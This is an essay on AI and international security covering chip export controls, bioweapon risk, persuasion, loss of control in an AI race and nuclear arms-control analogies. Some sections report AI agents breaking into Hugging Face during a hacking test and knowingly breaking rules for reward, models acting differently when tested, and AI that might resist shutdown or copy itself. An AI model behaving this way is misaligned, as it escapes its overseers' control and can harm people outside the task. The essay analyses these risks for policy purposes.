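Governments can also coerce each other by withholding ordinary goods. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions on chips. Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down during the trade war of 2025. AI could make such coercion more powerful if hospitals, banks and factories all came to rely on a few foreign data centres.

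### American restrictions on chips for China

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell such chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A later policy change left this requirement in doubt until officials confirmed it in May 2026 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

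Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials then began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and independent testers had to check the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May officials had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the number the two companies had requested, according to congressional figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

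China then refused many of the chips the United States was willing to sell. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reported. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China without publicly explaining why. Beijing seems to have accepted having less computing power for now to avoid becoming more dependent on American firms.

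Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting computers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. On 16 November the bureau moved to stop this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of smuggling to China.

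Losing a quarter of its computing power to restrictions would be expensive for China, but it would not stop Chinese AI. The remaining three quarters would have to grow by a third to make up the loss. By a simple calculation, that would take about five months if capacity were doubling every year. The delay would be longer if the restrictions also slowed that growth, and shorter if enforcement was weak.

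China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options", according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Each government could hurt the other, which gave both a reason to hold back. But the truce remained fragile. On 30 November Washington warned American firms of growing risks in China, and Beijing announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots on national security grounds, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

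Americans disagree about whether restricting chip sales to China works. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that bans push China to improve its own chips, while sales would make it dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that sales would help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In 2026 Beijing limited its purchases even when Washington allowed them, which counts against Huang's hope of dependence. But events that year also show that some chips get through the restrictions. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged to members of Congress on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules. Meeks added that Huang did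 not specifically say they were Nvidia's.

Fear of war explains most of this policy. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The licence rules single out countries under an arms embargo, and restrict Brazil and Malaysia because chips might pass through them to China. Washington has no comparable policy towards Germany. The November rule also exempts computing for online shops' recommendation systems, which suggests that American officials were not mainly trying to hold back Chinese commerce. One bill before Congress would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

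Dependence on another country's AI can cause trouble even without a military rivalry, though. In a dispute over taxes, a government could threaten to cut off an ally's rented AI, and the ally might give way even if neither expected a war. France would have reason to worry about this if its hospitals ran on German AI. If a government repeated the threat, other customers would start looking for a safer supplier. Still, fear of war explains the chip restrictions much better than it explains the risks of dependence in general.

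### Mass-casualty weapons in more hands

Fearon doubts that AGI would let one great power disarm another. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he worries more about individuals and small groups, because he expects AGI to speed up the spread of weapons that can kill very large numbers of people, especially biological and chemical ones. Such weapons were already becoming more accessible, partly because knowledge and equipment had spread. AI could supply expertise that used to take years to acquire, and could also make laboratory accidents more common by bringing more people into risky work.

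Deterrence offers little protection here, because a small group may have no cities to threaten and no known location. Fearon remarks that if AGI enabled people everywhere to build and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 people, or one in every 100 million, want to cause a pandemic, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 8 per cent a year. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 55 per cent, even though each person would still almost certainly fail. A modest amount of help to many people could therefore matter more than a great deal of help to one government.

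Fearon is slightly less worried about states, because they can deter one another, have treaties against such weapons, and would struggle to protect their own people from a disease they had released.

Experts do not know how much AI would help a would-be attacker, which Pruet and colleagues list among the main technical uncertainties about AI and security. Miles Brundage expects AI to make biological weapons much easier to develop, but a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, cited by Fearon, found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. Fearon also points out that a group that has learned how to make a weapon still has to produce and deliver it in quantity, which is difficult and easier for the authorities to detect. A contagious disease would remove much of that obstacle. Fearon's case therefore rests more on a plausible mechanism and a very large possible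 loss than on measured results.

A pandemic would kill people in France and Germany however good their relations were, so the appeal to fear of war fails in this case. It might destabilise relations between major states if the victims blamed a government with links to the attackers, and Fearon expects some of the danger to come from groups whose ties to states are unclear. But the threat could also lead rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks the United States and China may have a similar interest in controlling AI for biology. He expects this to be much harder, because the same research could produce enormous medical benefits and inspectors would struggle to tell medical work from dangerous work.

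### Persuasion and distrust

Fearon's other worry is what he calls mass subversion. AI could help individuals, groups and governments run influence campaigns that make people distrust one another. This distrust makes it harder for a society to act together, including on the dangers of AI. Fearon thinks this is already happening because of social media and other changes in how people get news, and that AI is hardly necessary for it.

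There is some evidence that AI is already good at persuasion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. An advantage over human experts would not by itself determine election results, because campaigns first have to get people's attention and their opponents can use the same systems.

Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks AI is more likely to increase scepticism and division. He could be right even if AI becomes more persuasive, because a voter who gets a different message from each of ten persuasive systems may end up trusting none of them.

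AI makes propaganda easier, as cheap printing and radio did, so the change is one of degree. Fear of war explains part of the international alarm, because a government has more reason to worry about divisions among its citizens if an enemy might exploit them in a crisis. But governments would object even to a friendly state that could reliably choose their leaders by persuading their voters, because that state would gain control of their policy without fighting. The evidence so far falls well short of showing that any state can do this.

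### AI agents that act without permission

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the research group METR each published a report on the incident in August. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to gain reward, the score their training has taught them to increase.

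No government ordered this attack, and its target was a company. But an agent that can escape from a test can reach a ministry's computers in another country about as easily as a company's at home. That country's government would see an intrusion from a rival's leading AI laboratory and have to decide whether it was deliberate.

Frequent accidents would make it harder to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose a country suffers ten deliberate intrusions a year and two accidental ones that look the same. Each intrusion is then 83 per cent likely to be deliberate. With 30 accidents a year, the figure falls to 25 per cent. At that rate, a government that always retaliated would usually punish an innocent party, while one that always accepted the explanation of an accident would give its enemies an easy excuse.

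Computer worms have caused similar problems by spreading much further than their authors intended. But a worm generally repeats the methods its author gave it, while an AI agent can look for new methods if its first ones fail.

The American government's response was limited. In September, Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. Another Times report that month described Washington as starting to respond but still mostly inactive.

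Fear of war largely explains why an accident with an AI agent could disturb relations between states. If a French company's AI agent accidentally broke into a German ministry's computer network, the two governments would probably settle the matter with an apology, compensation and an investigation. Between the United States and China, the same event could look like preparation for an attack. An accident that did great damage by itself, for instance by shutting down a country's power supply in winter, could disturb relations even between states that don't fear war with each other.

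### Losing control in a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to AGI. A country may lose the race, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and could harm every country even if none attacked another.

The danger comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they reward a system for behaviour that scores well, but they can see little of why it behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system might act quite differently once people rely on it. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, as the war scenarios in Chupilkin's experiment also suggested. This makes hidden problems harder to find in advance.

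A superintelligent system could do harm without being hostile. It could reach almost any goal more easily with more resources and without interruption, so it might take things that people need and stop them from switching it off. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade someone to leave it running.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar's review that year concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none. Fearon complains that nobody can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as biological warfare would have been before modern medicine discovered viruses. This is a fair answer to anyone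 who dismisses the danger, but it does not help much in estimating the risk.

Racing makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe and draws money and people away from that work. It encourages secrecy and makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety. Developers can also get ahead by dropping precautions, because unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who could not accept defeat by a rival might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control.

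The least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. If each of 72 developers had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 52 per cent. With only five developers, it would be 5 per cent. Few organisations can now afford the most advanced training, so the lower figure is closer to the present situation. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available equipment.

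In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued instead that the United States should race, because a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to slow down once ahead. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home.

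They also doubt that the two governments are fully committed to a race. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

AI could cause this kind of harm because it might resist an engineer who tries to shut it down. Ordinary cost-reducing technologies can't do this, although they can be dangerous in other ways, as when a boiler explodes or a chemical plant poisons a river. The danger from AI would exist even if no government feared war. French and German companies competing for customers could cut the same corners, and a system that escaped from a laboratory in Paris would threaten people in Berlin however friendly their governments were. Fear of a rival makes the problem worse because it gives governments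 a reason not to regulate their own companies, an argument the Trump administration has used.

No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety, even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think such cooperation might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. But governments may find it harder to share methods for controlling AI, because a system that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army.

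## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

People have proposed many nuclear precedents for AI, including permissive action links, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert material from nuclear plants to bombs. Each is most likely to work for AI if AI shares the features that made it work in the nuclear case.

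### Seven features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Fighting or deterring wars | Producing goods and services, with military uses as well |
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Whether success is visible | Other countries can detect a test explosion | Progress is gradual and often secret |
| Scarce inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, at least for now |
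| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A finished model is a computer file |
| Defences | No reliable defence against a large attack | Partial defences against some uses, weak ones against others |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since 1945 | Experts and governments disagree |

What countries would lose from a ban on a technology depends largely on its main use. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' essay on non-proliferation, and a country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 could therefore offer most states help with reactors in exchange for forgoing the bomb. Nobody can offer the same exchange for AI, because the models that do ordinary work are largely the ones that worry people.

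A government that signs a nuclear treaty mainly restricts itself, since it owns the missiles. To limit AI, it would have to find out what several companies were doing and then restrict them. An AI treaty would therefore need strong domestic regulation.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and within a week an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. Governments have no comparable way to learn that a foreign laboratory has trained a better model. The exact moment a rival does so may also matter less. An AI Frontiers essay points out that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Coming second in AI is therefore easier to tolerate, but negotiators have no obvious threshold to set. The essay accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage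 but considers this unproven.

Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists copied the design closely, but they still needed years to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model gets the finished product. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up one byte, a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. But the thief would still need a great many chips to run it for a whole army or economy, so one theft would not make two rivals equal.

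No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but people can defend against some uses of AI, for instance by repairing software flaws before an attacker finds them. This is one reason to let AI spread, since the people who run hospitals and power stations could use it to protect their systems. The argument is much weaker for engineered diseases, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

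Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but no comparable event has shown what AI could do. According to VOA, in November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good", while Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. It is hard for two governments to agree on limits if politicians in one of them disagree about whether AI needs many.

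### Whether the comparison is useful anyway

Hatz argues that a list of differences does not make the comparison useless. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear field, then checked their references for more. She left out works that discussed the analogy without properly examining a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

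The 43 works she kept deal with four problems: controlling a transformative technology in its early years, managing security risks between states, designing international institutions and agreements, and regulating safety at home. In the early-years group, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers cannot rely on doing safety research just before they succeed, because key ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for it. In the security group, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a race for patents. They found that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to use immature systems sooner.

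Many of the works on institutions examine an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress that inspectors could not track software the way they track uranium. The works on domestic safety are more optimistic. One recommends requiring AI developers, like the operators of nuclear reactors, to show that certain risks are below a set level.

Hatz's main finding is that authors use the comparison for purposes that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted MAD into MAIM, and they draw warnings from policies that failed. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to take seriously. International control of AI sounds less naive to someone who knows that the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy.

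This fairly describes how scholars use the analogy, but it is weaker evidence that the analogy leads them to correct conclusions. Hatz counts the comparison as useful both when a nuclear policy would suit AI and when it clearly would not, so almost any comparison would pass her test. Scholars who drew on the history of electricity might have reported the same benefits. Hatz also reviewed only authors who already thought nuclear lessons were worth drawing.

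The AI Frontiers essay argues that policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would not work for AI. This is a harder test than whether the comparison helps people think, so the essay can be right even if Hatz is right that it does. The essay also points out a drawback that Hatz does not weigh, which is that time spent designing an IAEA for AI is time not spent improving the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aircraft and telecommunications. Such bodies seem well suited to most commercial AI. They would help less with a military rivalry, because countries that set aviation standards together all want aircraft to land safely, whereas each side in a rivalry may want the other's AI to fail.

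### Chips, uranium and inspection

The essay describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. For bombs and reactors, that is enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this gives governments more influence over chips than they could have over data or algorithms, which are intangible.

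AI Frontiers replies that smugglers already get chips past the controls, that Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls cannot bring back a trained model once a developer has released it.

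Even if suppliers could control chips, governments would need to agree on what to forbid and check that nobody was cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation. If the technology is widespread, a close look reveals military and commercial secrets. Arms control is therefore least likely when both conditions hold, because states would not accept inspections thorough enough to catch cheating.

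Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, because military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and inspections could expose sensitive information. A satellite can photograph a country's missile silos without revealing anything about its banks. To learn whether a data centre is training a customer service system or a military one, inspectors might have to examine the training data and the model itself, which are among the owner's most valuable secrets.

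Mauricio Baker, another scholar in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. For instance, chip factories could record where each advanced chip went, inspectors could check that the chips were still there, and data centres could record how much computing each training run used.

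A limit on the size of training runs would avoid much of Vaynman and Volpe's problem, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when they banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But a limit on size would also stop civilian projects that nobody objected to. This hardly mattered with missiles, which had few civilian uses.

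A hypothetical example shows how accurate the counting would have to be. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them. If each of the 30,000 missing chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could carry out about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is roughly five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but well below the largest recent training runs. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training a model on that largest scale.

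Confidence in a limit on AI chips could not last long. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025, 30,000 hidden chips would do the work of 270,000 of today's after two years. The limit would have to become stricter every year to have the same effect, and each revision would mean another negotiation. By contrast, the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next.

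Chip inspection is a good answer to the claim that nobody could verify an AI treaty. It is much better suited to verifying a limit on the largest training runs than a ban on military AI, because inspectors can learn from chips how much computing is being done but very little about its purpose.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to producing bomb-grade material, and send inspectors into every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

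By the table's standards, conditions were unusually good. Only one government had the bomb, and its ingredients were scarce and had to be made in huge plants. People had seen what the weapon did. Hatz writes that Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after the war as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people were willing to consider giving up a monopoly.

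The plan still failed. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before inspections began, while the United States wanted working inspections first. This was a commitment problem, because whichever side went first would have had to trust the other to keep its promise. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

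The failure of the Baruch Plan weakens the idea that the difficulty of controlling software is the main obstacle to an AI treaty. Uranium was far easier to control than AI models are, yet Washington and Moscow still could not agree on how to control it. Better ways to inspect data centres would be useful, but they would not persuade a government to accept an agreement that left it permanently behind. If Washington proposed to freeze every country's stock of chips at its present level, Beijing would probably conclude, much as Moscow did about the Baruch Plan, that the proposal would lock in an American lead.

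Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT, which became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues have proposed an "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have the most advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. The benefits of AI would be easier to share than those of warheads, so in this respect AI may suit a treaty better than nuclear weapons did.

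The failure of the Baruch Plan is a single case, so it supports only modest conclusions. Stalin might have wanted a bomb whatever Baruch offered, and then the failure would reflect his aims more than the difficulty of arms control. But it is evidence against expecting shared fear alone to produce agreement. In 1946 the fear was well founded and widely shared, and the two sides still could not agree on who should disarm first.

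### Whether a private company can own it

Governments controlled atomic weapons from the start, so Baruch's plan did not have to deal with private firms. Private ownership of AI became a serious political issue in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said the government had never before given an American company that label.

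Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* described the dispute as a power struggle between the corporation and the nation-state. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had made that case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which takes literally Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson begins by claiming that international law depends on force, because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. Like Fearon, he points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons limit what even the strongest government can do to it.

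Thompson then argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to set conditions for the armed forces, the US government would have had every reason to destroy it. If AI is as powerful as Amodei expects, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a base of power that could rival the American military. It must leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. Thompson accepts that current models are far from that powerful and says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He thinks there is also a good democratic argument against letting an unelected executive decide, but his own argument is mainly about what people with armies will tolerate.

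Dwarkesh Patel replied the same month in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He agreed that the Pentagon was entitled to refuse Anthropic's terms, since no army should rely on a supplier that can cut it off, but he objected to the threat to ruin the company for declining a sale. He also rejected the nuclear comparison because a nuclear bomb "does one thing", whereas AI is more like industrialisation, with thousands of uses in every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas and bomber aircraft, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving governments control of every factory. Patel wants the same approach for AI, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

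The steel seizure of 1952 supports both Thompson's view that a government at war will try to take over a private industry it depends on and Patel's view that a free society can stop it. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. Nuclear history also includes an option beyond Thompson's two. A 1954 law let American companies own and run reactors under government licence, while the government kept full control of bombs.

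Applying that division to AI would be difficult. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory producing cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. A government can license a reactor and forbid a bomb because they are different machines, but a rule against dangerous uses of AI has to depend more on what people ask a model to do. Such a rule can work for crimes that the police can investigate afterwards, such as many cyberattacks. It is less adequate for an engineered pandemic, because punishment would come too late. There are no police to enforce such a rule between states, and neither government can easily see what the other is using its models for, which is the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe identified.

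Patel's argument also relies on competition between AI companies. Several sell similar models, so the Pentagon could buy from another one instead of trying to break Anthropic. He says he would agree that private ownership was unacceptable if a single organisation became able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, with a lead that nobody could close. His disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about how far ahead any one organisation will get. Industrialisation is the better comparison if many firms stay close to the frontier, but the comparison with the bomb becomes much stronger if one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, and few governments would then leave the technology in private hands.

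Even people who favour government control of AI have reason to worry about how officials would use it. Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough for a government to use against models that criticise its policies or refuse to help with surveillance. Nuclear rules are harder to misuse in this way because enriched uranium has a physical definition that officials can't stretch to cover unwelcome opinions.

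Thompson argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons and China cannot buy the best chips, China loses little by destroying TSMC's factories in Taiwan and could deny advanced AI to everyone by doing so. Amodei would probably not welcome this conclusion. Thompson would rather keep China dependent on the factories, so that it has a reason to leave them alone. The nuclear comparison is therefore a reason both to withhold chips from a rival and to fear what the rival would do without them. Thompson's alternative works only if China is willing to keep depending on foreign chips, and Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest that it is not very willing.

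### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China began formal talks on AI as part of a broader effort to improve relations. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI.

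The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave leaders a quick way to explain themselves, though it did not limit any weapons. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, suggests that an AI channel could serve the same purpose after an accidental intrusion by AI agents.

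In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing have not publicly defined an AI incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Private ownership of AI adds another difficulty. A president can ask his generals whether a missile is missing, but if a company's AI agents have broken into a foreign network, the company may find out first, and the official on the hotline may know nothing about it.

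Sharing safety methods also has a nuclear precedent. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. The same is likely to be true of AI. General advice on running tests reveals little, but detailed results could show a rival how good the model is and how to attack it.

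The most specific result so far is the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Bessent said it applies to any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It covers far more than the promise Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that officials have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says AI should remain under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans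 in charge of military AI*.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Nuclear planners, by contrast, could agree on what they were trying to prevent.

The armed forces have made steadier progress through older channels. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also mentioned reducing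 nuclear risks in a joint statement. These talks follow the nuclear precedent more closely than the AI dialogue does, because they concern ships, aircraft and weapons that all three governments own.

None of this limits how capable AI may become. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, nine years after the hotline. By then each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to let in inspectors, which an AI treaty would probably need.
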